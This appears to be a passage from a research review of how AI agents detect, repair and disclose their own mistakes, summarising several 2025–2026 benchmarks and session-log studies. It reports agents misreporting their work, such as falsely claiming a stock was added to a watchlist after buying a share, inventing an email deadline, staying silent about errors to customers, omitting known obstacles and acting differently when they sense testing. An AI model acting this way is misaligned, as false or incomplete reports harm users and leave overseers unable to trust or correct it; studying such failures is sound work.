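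The researchers also tell ReCoF which step contains the error, an advantage that a real supervisor would lack. They didn't intervene in the agents' work, so the results don't show that acting on ReCoF's predictions would help agents finish more tasks. Advice may also be unable to fix an error that an agent can't repair, such as the missing network address in Snorkel's data.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that intervening when an agent is predicted to fail can make results worse, even if the predictions are accurate. They trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail. On held-out tasks it scored 0.94 on a measure of ranking accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its history. On HotPotQA questions, GLM-4.7's success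 rate stayed at 70.3% under the best version of this scheme, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 64.0% to 38.5%.

As with reviewing answers, whether intervening helps depends on how many failures it prevents and how many successes it spoils. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening prevented 12% of Qwen3-8B's failures and spoiled 56% of its successes. At those rates, intervening helps only if the agent would otherwise fail more than 82% of the time. Qwen3-8B failed about 89% of the pilot tasks, and in the full test the best scheme raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

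To find out what an intervention does to a particular run, researchers need to continue that run both with and without it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B on household tasks in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026). Their intervention was to have the agent look at its surroundings again. Across 106 tasks, this rescued two runs and spoiled six when the agent's information was already correct. It rescued 17 and spoiled ten when the researchers had replaced the agent's latest observation with an outdated one.

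In a separate set of tasks with outdated observations, ten runs that would have failed succeeded when the agent looked again. Eight of the ten also succeeded when the harness hid what the agent would have seen, so new information was not the main reason for the rescues. The extra step itself seems to have changed what the agent did next.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a program to estimate the chance of success with and without the intervention, checking at up to three points in each run. Over 300 new runs, using the program raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, turning 11 failures into successes and two successes into failures. ReCoF predicts only once, at the error's onset, before the agent has had a chance to react.

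## Errors that stay hidden for many steps

Most errors that agents repair without help show up almost at once. A hidden error produces no immediate warning. If an agent copies a figure from the wrong year into a spreadsheet, for example, every later step can run normally on the wrong number. Researchers study how agents cope with such errors by starting an agent partway through a run that has already gone wrong, with the error present in both its history and the files and records it has to work with.

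### Continuing a failed run

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes an early test of this kind. Letta, a company that develops long-lived AI agents, had a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, attempt Terminal-Bench tasks, which agents carry out by typing commands. It then asked five other models to continue from where the failed runs ended. These models scored 11.2% on average, compared with 26.3% when they started from scratch.

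The ranking of the models also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest from a clean start (34.8%) but came third at recovery, while GPT-5 scored only 20.2% from a clean start and came first at recovery. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability, but five models provide limited evidence for this. *Recovery-Bench* also acknowledges in its abstract that GPT-5 underperformed in the clean test, which may explain part of the reversal. The recovery test included only tasks that GPT-4o-mini had failed. These were probably harder than the full set, which would lower scores even if the failed runs had left no damage.

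Letta also varied how much the models inherited. Scores fell when the models received only the altered environment, fell further when they also received a summary of the earlier commands, and were lowest with the full command history. The record of what went wrong seems to have misled the models more than it helped them find the error. Sinha and colleagues found something similar with running totals, where wrong answers in the history led to new mistakes.

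Models have since become much better at these tasks. The leaderboard for a later version of Terminal-Bench lists scores above 83% for GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Fable when they start from scratch. But agents still do much worse when they inherit flawed work. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gave five leading coding agents work that a predecessor had submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests. The agents had the original request and could have checked the work against it. Their success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started the same tasks from scratch, so the drop cannot be due to harder tasks. The agents tended to accept the inherited work as correct and do only what seemed to be left.

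### Tracing a failure to its cause

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on hidden errors. Its agents work on a simulated personal computer with up to 17 web applications, including email, banking and food delivery, that keep their data from step to step. The researchers joined short tasks from an existing benchmark, MyPCBench, into longer ones in which the result of one part feeds into the next, so a mistake can spread. Before any agent tried a combined task, software calculated the correct value at every stage, which the researchers could use to find where a run first went wrong.

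One paper defines the root cause of a failure as the earliest action that the agent never undid and that it took while it could still have completed the task. In one run, a user asked for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a salad chain. At step 3, the agent, Kimi-K3, failed to open the order history, where it could have looked up the usual order. It carried on anyway, and the error became evident only at step 43, when it wrongly reported that it had finished.

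Hu and colleagues turned failures into tests by correcting any unrelated mistakes before the root cause and replaying the run to a point 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause. An agent then took over with the task, the recorded history and up to 20 recent screenshots. It had up to 100 more steps and no warning that anything was wrong. There was also no user who might object, a limitation that *SecondChance* (2026) points out. The test set contains 2,250 of these starting points, from 619 failed runs by six agents on 100 tasks. In the main experiment, each agent took over from its own failures.

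### How long the errors stayed hidden

The median error became explicit 17 steps after its root cause, and 78.1% took at least three steps. Of the 602 errors that became explicit during the run, 60.0% did so only at the final step. In those cases the agent had no clear evidence of the error while it was still working, and the first person who could catch it was whoever received the result. The 60.0% figure partly reflects how failures were classified, since 12.7% of the failures came from agents running out of steps, which can only become certain at the end.

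Planning and perception errors, meaning poor decisions and misreadings, accounted for 57.3% of root causes. Execution errors, such as clicking the wrong control or mistyping a value, accounted for 19.1%, and the rest came from stopping too early or running out of steps. EvoCUA-32B, for example, counted nine award categories in a document that listed ten, then ordered nine trophies. GPT 5.5 emailed a colleague a summary of a project document it had never opened, including an invented deadline. Neither agent got an error message, because the shop could process an order for nine trophies and the email could be sent with an invented deadline.

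In some long failures, the agent did not use evidence it could see. EvoCUA-32B once tried to type a command that never reached the terminal. It then waited 96 times in a row for the command to finish, although the screen showed an empty prompt.

### What the agents noticed and repaired

Hu and colleagues measured awareness by having a language model read the agent's first three passages of reasoning after the takeover and check whether the agent noticed any problem in the earlier work. They counted a full recovery when at least one of three runs met every requirement of the task. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the six takeover points. The clean-start scores are for the original MyPCBench tasks, also with three tries.

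| Agent | Tasks solved from a clean start | Own errors noticed | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 18.8–44.0% | 0.0–7.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 14.3–25.8% | 0.0–1.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 14.1–26.1% | 0.0–0.9% |

Kimi-K3 solved two-thirds of the tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5% of its own errors, while OpenCUA-72B solved only 5.1% and noticed up to 26.1%. Being good at the tasks therefore did not guarantee that an agent would notice its mistakes. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the agents faced different errors. A strong agent fails mainly on difficult tasks, whereas OpenCUA-72B failed on nearly everything, probably including tasks where its mistakes were easy to see. The combined tasks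 were also longer than those in the clean-start test.

The low awareness figures are weak evidence of how agents respond to an obvious fault, because Hu and colleagues left out any takeover point that came after the error had become explicit. To notice the error, an agent usually had to question work that still looked plausible.

The language model that judged full recovery may have been slightly too strict. People judged 80 of the tasks and passed 20. The model passed 15 of those 20 and none of the others.

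### Noticing without repairing

Averaged over the six agents, runs in which the agent noticed the error passed the final check 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the others. These rates seem to come from a more lenient check than the table's, because full recovery in the table averages under 11% even at each agent's best takeover point. Under the same standard, a single run could not succeed more often than the best of three. The gap between the two groups, only 3.4 points, is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

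Hu and colleagues report that agents often identified a problem but left the wrong data in place, or corrected only some of its effects. Some effects may also be impossible to fix. An agent that discovers the tenth award category after buying nine trophies can order another one, but it can't unsend an email that gave an invented deadline.

The way the researchers measured awareness may also narrow the gap. An agent that noticed the error after its first three passages of reasoning counted as unaware. Other agents may have corrected the error during ordinary work without recognising it, as agents did with 172 errors in ReInBench.

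A second benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, from *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also measures noticing errors separately from repairing them. Its 1,216 cases come from failed runs by 12 agents on ordinary desktop tasks, and the agent being tested takes over up to five steps after the error. GPT 5.1 noticed 33.9% of the errors when working alone and 34.6% when paired with Jedi-7B, a small model that locates where to click on the screen. When taking over one step after the error, GPT 5.1 completed 16.5% of the tasks alone and 44.2% with Jedi-7B. More accurate clicking would help on any task, so the gap is not purely a difference in recovery, but it shows how an agent can recognise a problem and be unable to fix it. Across the stronger agents, errors in planning or in judging progress were much harder to recover from than misplaced clicks.

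### Taking over later

In GUI-RobustEval, agents completed fewer tasks when they took over longer after an error. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of tasks when it took over one step after the error and 33.5% when it took over five steps after. Bu and colleagues suggest that the computer drifts further from the state the task requires and that the growing record of mistaken work misleads the agent.

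CUA-Recovery extends the delay until the agent no longer receives the screenshot showing the root cause. That screenshot drops out of the 20 the agent receives between 20 and 25 steps after the root cause. As the delay grew from 20 to 25 steps, GPT 5.5 noticed more errors (21.0%, up from 16.2%) but fully recovered from fewer failures (18.9%, down from 25.5%). Claude Opus 4.8 also noticed more errors (27.3%, up from 18.8%), but its recovery rate fell from 7.7% to zero.

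Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. As work continues, an error produces more visible symptoms, so the agent has more reason to suspect a mistake. But the agent can no longer see how the problem began, and more of its work depends on the mistake. If the document listing the award categories is out of view, the agent might notice that one winner has no trophy, but it would have to reopen the document to find out why.

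The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Awareness fell over the same interval for Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B. The strongest agents also had few failures to take over. GPT 5.5 had 69 starting points and Opus 4.8 had 139, spread across all six delays, so one or two cases could account for the changes. The cases also differed between delays. Their number fell from 602 at the root cause to 231 after 25 steps, because only runs whose error was still hidden could supply the later ones. Following the same failures through every delay would give a clearer answer.

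### Training on recoveries

If agents rarely see late repairs during training, supplying some examples might help. Hu and colleagues took failed runs from 377 tasks and had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue them with hints. The first hint identified the faulty step. If the model still failed after eight attempts, the next hint added the evidence that contradicted the step, and a third listed the affected data. If all three hints failed, a stronger model made one attempt. The researchers kept only continuations that completed the task, removed the hints, and trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the resulting 8,577 examples.

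Any extra practice in the same applications might have improved the model, so the researchers trained a second copy on a similar amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks. The table's first two result columns show recovery from the original model's failures, averaged over the six takeover points. Odysseys is a set of tasks on live websites outside the training environment.

| Training data | Errors noticed | Full recovery | Clean start, MyPCBench | Clean start, Odysseys |
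|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on recoveries helped more than training on successful runs by every measure. Awareness rose by 15.3 points, compared with 3.7 for the control, but the model still fully recovered from fewer than one in fifty failures. The largest practical gain was on tasks started from scratch. An agent makes errors on those tasks too, and the scores don't show whether the training taught it to repair them, avoid them, or both.

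The trained model also took over other agents' failed runs. Starting at the root cause, it fully recovered from 16.6% of Kimi-K3's failures, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself, although Kimi-K3 was far better from a clean start. The comparison favours the trained model because the test includes only situations in which Kimi-K3 had already failed. The trained model had lost its advantage by 15 steps after the root cause.

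Too much training on looking for errors can hurt a model's performance. Bu and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of ordinary steps and steps in which an agent reflected on a mistake. Its success rate on desktop tasks peaked at 21.4% when a tenth of the steps were reflective. When three-tenths were reflective, it fell to 14.8%, lower than with none. The model may have become too likely to treat its correct work as wrong, like the models that spoiled right answers on review.

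### Going back to an earlier state

An agent that can't correct an error directly might instead return to a point before the error happened. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this. They took successful runs, had a copy of the agent deliberately go off course for a step or two, and then let the agent continue. They counted a recovery only if the screen matched the one from before the detour almost exactly and replaying the rest of the original actions completed the task.

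Agents rarely went back without being told to. Given up to ten steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored the earlier state in 6.4% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 5.2%. When the researchers told agents to go back and showed them a screenshot of the target, success rose by an average of 17.9 percentage points, so the agents could undo more than they normally tried to.

These low rates may exclude some successful repairs. An agent that corrected a wrong entry and went on with the task would have moved past the earlier state, and the test would count that as a failure. This may be why Sonnet 4.6 scored higher, at 27.0%, when it had only two steps.

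Restoring an earlier state did little for overall results. Bang and colleagues added a program that watched for errors and, when it found one, prompted the agent to restore an earlier state. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 38.8% to 41.6%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With only two runs of each experiment, both changes are within normal variation. When an agent restored the state imperfectly, it sometimes carried on as if it had succeeded. One agent scrolled through a font menu that was no longer on the screen. A harness that keeps checkpoints can avoid this problem, as long as it can reverse the changes.

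### Why reported recovery rates differ so much

In ReInBench, agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks. An agent could do this and still perform as agents did in CUA-Recovery, where full recovery never exceeded 25.5% and was usually below 10%.

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and repairs 55 of them. ReInBench would report a repair rate of 55%. CUA-Recovery would exclude those 55 because it uses only failed runs and traces each failure to an action the agent never undid. It would retest the agent on some of the remaining 45. If the agent recovered from 10% of those, it would score 10% on CUA-Recovery, even though it had dealt with about 60 of the 100 errors.

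The two tests also measure success differently. ReInBench counts each error an agent repairs, while CUA-Recovery requires the agent to finish the task. Agents in ReInBench often failed to finish even after repairing every error.

Hidden errors are probably also rarer in ReInBench, where agents usually recognised an error almost at once. Of the desktop errors that agents visibly recognised and repaired, Duan and colleagues found that 73.3% were gone within two further steps. The labellers worked from records of the runs and had no list of correct values for every stage, so they may have missed errors that never became visible, which would inflate the repair rate. Neither benchmark measures the share of all errors that agents repair, because ReInBench may miss some hidden errors and CUA-Recovery excludes errors that agents fix themselves.

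A supervisor can often reasonably wait a short time after an agent makes a visible error, if the next action can be reversed, but waiting doesn't help when nobody has seen the error. To catch Kimi-K3's mistake before step 43, a supervisor would have had to open the Sweetgreen order history and compare it with what the agent was ordering.

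## Repairing the damage and telling the user

An agent that has found its own mistake still has to undo the effects and tell the people affected. CUA-Recovery couldn't test disclosure because its agents had no user to tell. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Heck and their colleague Adar Avsian gave agents tasks in which something had already gone wrong. Some of the tasks involved a live conversation with a customer. They scored repair, task completion and disclosure separately.

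### A mistake that returns a success message

In one of the errors, an agent in a phone company's support chat enables roaming on the wrong line, and the tool returns a success message because the command worked. To recover fully, the agent has to switch roaming off on that line, solve the customer's actual problem, leave the rest of the account alone and tell the customer about the mistake.

The researchers collected these errors from models' own work instead of planting them. Ten open models attempted 487 tasks from three existing benchmarks, which produced 4,568 runs. A program flagged 1,886 changes that differed from the expected result. Some differences are valid alternatives, so after choosing a sample, the researchers used an AI scan to find doubtful cases and reviewed each one. The final set has 129 saved states, each captured just after an error: 38 from customer-service conversations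 in telecoms and banking (τ²-bench), 37 from scripted series of requests (BFCL) and 54 from tasks in personal apps (AppWorld).

Twelve models then continued from the saved states. The ten open models ran all three sets, while the two hosted models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, skipped AppWorld. Each model tried each state once at each of four levels of help:

1. No help.
2. A notice: "Note: an earlier action taken in this conversation was a mistake."
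3. The location, which adds the exact command and where it appears in the history.
4. A repair plan, which adds what the command changed, a tested way to undo it if the researchers had one, and when to involve the user.

An error counts as corrected if its effect is gone when the run ends. A complete recovery also requires the agent to pass the benchmark's original test for task success and a separate check for side effects, which tests whether other protected data is still intact. In customer-service conversations, the agent must also meet the customer's request, follow company policy, make no false claims and tell the customer about the error, either before or after fixing it.

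Before testing any agent, the researchers also tried to determine whether each error could be fixed. They fixed 57 of the errors and proved from the software's code that 15 were unfixable. They could not determine whether the remaining 57 were fixable.

### What each kind of help added

The table compares all 12 models, with 1,437 runs at each level of help, and GPT-6.1-sol, the best of them, with 75.

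| Help | Errors corrected, all models | Complete recoveries, all models | Errors corrected, GPT-6.1-sol | Complete recoveries, GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice | 2.3% | 1.9% | 21% | 15% |
| Location | 2.3% | 1.7% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 10.5% | 5.0% | 43% | 27% |

Across all models, saying that there was an error, or where it was, made almost no difference to how often they corrected it. GPT-6.1-sol made most of the unaided corrections, and the other 11 models together corrected only 12 errors in 1,362 unaided runs. In Tyen's 2023 tests of written reasoning, models fixed errors better when they were told where the errors were. To repair an account, the agent has to identify the wrong command and also work out what it changed and how to reverse it.

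GPT-6.1-sol did benefit from smaller hints in customer service, where its complete recoveries rose from 21% unaided to 24% with a notice, 29% with the location and 34% with a plan. On the BFCL states, it completed four of 37 recoveries unaided, two with a notice, one with the location and seven with a plan. These counts are small, but there is no sign in them that a hint reliably helps even the best model.

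To write a repair plan, someone must also have noticed the error, found its cause and worked out a fix. The 27% therefore mainly measures whether the model can carry out a repair and finish the task after others have done that work.

These rates include errors that nobody could have fixed. On the 37 customer-service and BFCL states with a demonstrated fix, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of recoveries when given a plan and 32% across the three other levels of help. The next best model, Gemma-4-31B, completed 27% with a plan, and six of the 12 models completed fewer than 10%. These figures come from one run per model, state and level of help. With three runs per state, GPT-6.1-sol completed 59% with a plan and Gemma-4-31B completed 29%.

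Many of the tasks were also hard to begin with. The open models had succeeded in only 28 of their 298 original customer-service runs, so some failures to recover were probably failures at the task itself. To separate the two kinds of failure, the researchers ran another experiment with the ten open models on 18 BFCL states. Each row of the table covers 180 runs.

| Starting point | Error corrected at the end | Task completed |
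|---|---|---|
| Error in place, no help | 2% | 2% |
| Error in place, repair plan | 27% | 15% |
| Error in place, plan with the exact commands | 41% | 18% |
| Harness has already repaired the error | 91% | 46% |
| Clean start, no error | not applicable | 36% |

Even when given the exact commands, the models corrected fewer than half of the errors. When the harness ran those commands itself, they completed about three times as many tasks as with a plan. They also did somewhat better than from a clean start, but that difference may be due to chance, and a model that resumes partway through has fewer turns left to get right. For these open models, software that could reverse a change helped more than instructions for reversing it.

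### Finished tasks with the damage still there

The original error remained in 40 of the 84 AppWorld runs that passed the task's own test. Some of those 40 runs left a duplicate payment. A benchmark that reported only task success would have counted all 84 as correct.

The customer-service test had a similar gap. Across all four levels of help, 147 runs passed, but only 45 of those were complete recoveries. On the BFCL states, all 56 passing runs were complete recoveries. BFCL checks the state of the software after every turn, which makes leftover damage much harder to miss. Whether a run can pass with an unrepaired error therefore depends a good deal on what the test checks.

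Task scores can also hide differences in how often models correct errors. In the repeated customer-service runs, GPT-5.5 passed the task test in 36 of 54 unaided attempts (67%) but corrected no errors. GPT-6.1-sol passed in 50 (93%) and corrected 27 errors (50%).

Correcting an error doesn't guarantee a finished task either. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten errors in customer service but never met the customer's request, so none of the ten was a complete recovery. All models together corrected the error in 54 customer-service runs with a plan, but only 17 of these were complete recoveries.

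Some agents left an error uncorrected and made further changes to whatever it had affected. After enabling roaming on the wrong line, for example, an agent might enable it there again or buy extra data for that line. On the customer-service states with a demonstrated fix, gpt-oss-20b did this in 26% of runs, Llama-3.1-8B in 25%, and GPT-6.1-sol in none. The researchers did not judge whether each further change was itself a mistake, but a person who later had to correct the account would have more changes to sort out.

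### Telling the user

The models differed more in how often they told the user about an error than on any other measure. This comparison used 18 customer-service states with a demonstrated fix, all from telecoms. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of its 54 runs, while no other model did so in more than 6%. Two-thirds of the other models' runs included a notice of the error or its location, so their failure to tell the user can't be explained entirely by not knowing that something was wrong.

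With a plan that reminded them to explain the error, six models told the user about the error in more than 60% of their runs. The smallest, Qwen3-4B, told the user in 67% of runs but corrected only 17% of the errors, and gpt-oss-20b told the user in 61% but corrected none. Telling customers about an error at least lets them ask for a human agent. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was better at repairs but told the user in only 6% of its runs, with or without a plan.

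Most of these models can evidently disclose an error, but they need prompting. A company could add a standing instruction to report mistakes. The experiment didn't test such an instruction alone, because the plans also described the specific error. A general instruction also can't help an agent disclose a mistake it hasn't noticed.

A language model judged the disclosures and had to quote the message in which the agent admitted the error. No person checked this measure. GPT-4.1 played the customers, so the results don't show how people react to such an admission or whether they understand it.

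A recovery counts as complete even if the agent fixes the error first and tells the customer afterwards. The researchers reason that the fix only restores the customer's own account, and that asking permission takes an extra turn. This is reasonable for a roaming setting, but some companies will want consent before any change to an account, especially when the agent has just made a wrong one.

GPT-6.1-sol's results depend heavily on whether the agent must disclose the error and get the customer's agreement before correcting it. In the repeated customer-service runs, it completed 32 recoveries out of 54 when it had the error's location, but only two of these would count under that requirement. Unaided, the number would fall from 20 to nine. With a plan that told it to ask first, the number would barely change, from 44 to 43. So GPT-6.1-sol usually repairs the account first and reports afterwards,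 unless it is told to ask. In the main study, its complete recoveries took a median of 15 model calls with a plan, compared with 11 without one.

Newer models won't necessarily report problems more reliably. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. On most other alignment tests, they scored roughly the same as GPT-6 Astra. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

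Failing to report a missing file is different from hiding a mistake, because the agent may not have caused the problem. The result for the user is similar, since work looks finished when part of it is not. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the models' system card describes the omitted obstacles as "known". If so, the models had the information and left it out, much like the models that stayed silent after a notice. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes it harder to tell from such tests how openly the model reports problems in ordinary use.

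### Errors with no way back

No run corrected any of the 15 errors that the researchers had proved unfixable. In one case, a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. No watchlist function was available at that point, so the agent placed an order to buy one share and told the user that the stock was now on the watchlist. The trading software could cancel an order but not delete it, so there was no way to restore the original records.

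The proof applies a strict standard, under which an error counts as corrected only if the original state is restored. A user would probably be happy with a cancelled order and an honest explanation, even if a record of the order remained. For errors like this one, the repair plans therefore separated restoring the original state, which was impossible, from limiting the damage, telling the user and finishing the rest of the task.

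The researchers also checked when errors became unfixable by going through 30 of the original BFCL runs step by step and testing whether a fix was still possible. In nine runs, a fix was possible just before the wrong action and impossible just after it. In 14, the error was still fixable at the end of the run. In the other seven, the researchers could not determine when the error became unfixable.

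In the first nine cases, noticing the error immediately would have been too late, so only a check before the action could have helped. In the 14, a supervisor could have waited and still been able to repair the error. Cases in real services may not divide so clearly, because the accounts in these tests change only when the agent or the script acts. A real customer with roaming on the wrong line could run up charges while the supervisor waits.

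Current models may be unable to fix an error even when a fix exists. Twelve of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix went uncorrected by every model in every run. In AppWorld, models with a plan restored a deleted record in only two of 60 attempts, although the researchers had shown that every deleted record could be restored.

On the BFCL states, the agent corrected the error in 84 runs with a plan but later undid the correction in 13 of them. Ten of these 13 runs came from open models, and in all ten the agent undid its repair after taking actions that the user hadn't requested. Nine of the ten ended with the error back in place. Agents also undid repairs made by the harness in 20 of the 180 runs that started from a corrected state. Checking once that an error is gone is therefore not quite enough, and another check at the end of the task would catch most of the remaining cases.

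Failed attempts add to the number of model calls needed per recovery. With a plan and a fixable error, a typical customer-service or BFCL run took seven to 12 model calls, whether or not it succeeded. Dividing all the calls by the number of complete recoveries gives 21 calls per recovery for GPT-6.1-sol and 27 for Gemma-4-31B, but 391 for Qwen3-235B and 415 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama's figure is high because it completed only one recovery in 37 attempts, not because its runs were unusually long. These figures exclude the work of finding each error and writing the plan.

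### Errors that researchers cause on purpose

Agents make different mistakes at different times, so their natural errors are hard to compare. *SecondChance* avoids this problem by giving every model the same saved errors, but this meant that most models were repairing another model's mistakes. GPT-6.1-sol was given open models' errors, which it might never have made itself, and its own errors may be harder to spot. The only other hosted model in the main study, GPT-5.4-mini, also comes from OpenAI, so the results can't show whether strong models from other companies would be as candid about errors.

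Other researchers cause the failure themselves, so they know exactly what went wrong and when. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could find another way to answer a question when a tool stopped working. They turned database queries into 4,450 functions and wrote 830 questions that an agent could each answer in at least two ways, for example by calling one function that gave the answer directly or by combining two others. The test harness disabled the first function the agent tried and left an alternative available.

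All the models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, became less accurate when this happened, though larger models were more accurate overall. The agents found it harder to form a backup plan when they had more functions to choose from. When the researchers disabled every route, some models used up all their turns without recognising that the question had become impossible. The models are now old, and the test covers only part of recovery, because a failed lookup does no damage and the agent only needs to try something else.

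Trying again can do damage if the first attempt succeeded. Suppose an agent charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent gets a timeout error, and if it sends the request again, the customer pays twice. The error message is misleading, as was the success message that followed a wrong action in the roaming case.

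Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, staged this kind of failure in 12 business tasks, such as renewing subscriptions and transferring money. They ran each task in pairs, once normally and once with the confirmation lost, keeping the random seed the same. They then calculated

conditional recovery = pairs in which both runs succeeded ÷ pairs in which the normal run succeeded

This separates recovery from ability at the task, because an agent that can't renew a subscription under normal conditions doesn't count as having failed to recover. Across 2,880 pairs, agents succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs. In only 46.7% of those pairs, they also succeeded when the confirmation was lost, which required carrying out the action exactly once.

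How well agents recovered depended heavily on the service they were using. When agents simply retried after any error, they duplicated an action in 53.3% of runs. A better method attaches a unique key to each request so that the server can detect and ignore repeats. Only three of the 12 services supported these keys. On those three, agents using keys always recovered, whereas simple retries had worked in only 40% of subscription renewals and 65% of wire transfers. On five services with no protection against repeats, simple retries duplicated the action in all 400 runs. Across all 12 tasks, the keys raised conditional recovery from 42.8% to 53.5%, but this difference may be due to chance because the gains came from so few tasks.

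The main study used two small Llama models and tested a method that included the retry rule, so its results reflect the harness and the services at least as much as the models' judgment. Sah and colleagues report a similar gap between normal success and recovery in two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

Both tests give the agent an error message when something fails, so it has to do much less to notice the problem. Tests with planted failures can show how an agent responds to a visible fault, but they may overestimate how well it would handle a mistake that looks like success.

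Experiments that deliberately cause faults help engineers choose a remedy for a particular fault. When Sah and colleagues made the connection fail before the action took effect, retrying caused no duplicates in the tasks the agents could normally do. When the failure came halfway through a change with several parts, simple retries, keys on individual requests and a local log of the agent's actions all failed. When only the confirmation was missing, it helped to check with the service whether the action had gone through before sending it again.

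## Who corrects coding agents in real sessions

Some developers publish the logs of their work with coding agents, including their own messages, the agent's replies and the commands it ran. These logs let researchers study correction in ordinary work, where nobody has planted an error or written a repair plan. But a developer who opens a file and fixes a wrong line leaves no message in the log, and one who gives up on the agent may never publish the session.

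### Finding errors through objections

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. About 12,200 of the sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, and the rest in a terminal, usually with Claude Code.

The researchers looked for what they call misalignment, a breakdown that shows up when the developer corrects the agent or objects to its work. Such a message is called pushback. GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes, with quotations as evidence for each. It then checked whether the quotations supported the claim, and kept 16,118 episodes. It rejected more than 5,000 because no developer had objected, and nearly as many because it could not tell from the log whether the agent had done the work. Two people then read 200 of the remaining episodes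 and judged 93% genuine.

The table shows what went wrong. One episode can belong to several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Type of problem | All episodes | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
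| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The two most common problems concern what the developer wants rather than the code. In one session, a developer asked whether a page of memes could have pagination. The agent added infinite scrolling, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. The code worked, so no test would have failed. In errors like this one, the person has information the agent lacks, which limits how much the agent could correct alone.

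### The 91% figure

Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution in only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33%. In the rest, the log does not show whether anyone fixed the problem. Developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success, so they often follow a working fix with a new request. In 91.49% of the visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%, or about 45 episodes.

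The dataset includes an error only if a developer objected to it, so it leaves out errors that the agent fixed first. The nine-tenths figure therefore does not measure people's share of all error recovery. In ReInBench, agents repaired about half of their errors, mostly within a few steps. A developer who read only the final reply would have had no reason to mention the repaired errors.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors and repairs 600 of them before the developer reads its replies. The developer fixes another 100 without comment and objects to the remaining 300. Tang and colleagues' method could detect only those 300. It could still yield the result that 91% of visible fixes followed pushback, although the agent had repaired twice as many errors by itself as the developer mentioned.

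The figures also leave out the developer's 100 quiet fixes, so they understate how much people repair by hand. Tang and colleagues say that 5.52% is probably too low for this reason. Developers took over in 7.31% of visible resolutions in editors and 3.02% in terminals, perhaps because the code is already open in an editor. Takeovers were most common when the agent had done more than the developer asked (13.33%), where pressing undo can be easier than describing what to remove.

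The logs omit some repairs by agents and some by developers. These omissions bias the result in opposite directions, and the logs can't be used to estimate the size of either. In Schegloff's terms, the listener started almost all the repairs in the dataset. The 91% shows that when a developer objected and the log recorded a fix, the agent usually completed the repair. Even this figure may be too high, since a developer who has just complained is more likely to acknowledge a fix than one who has given up.

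The 2.99% figure for self-correction is especially uncertain. Episodes enter the dataset only if they contain visible correction or pushback, but they count as self-corrected only if the error was fixed without explicit pushback. Few episodes can meet both conditions. The model that labeled the episodes also agreed with human experts about who resolved them in only 88% of 34 test cases, and the 12% disagreement is about four times the share labeled self-corrected.

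Malformed commands were an exception, with agents correcting 20.21% themselves. This must be a share of resolved episodes, because a fifth of all the roughly 463 malformed commands would be about twice the total number of self-corrections. It matches 19 self-corrections out of 94 resolved episodes. Malformed commands would then account for about two-fifths of all self-corrections, though they made up less than 3% of episodes.

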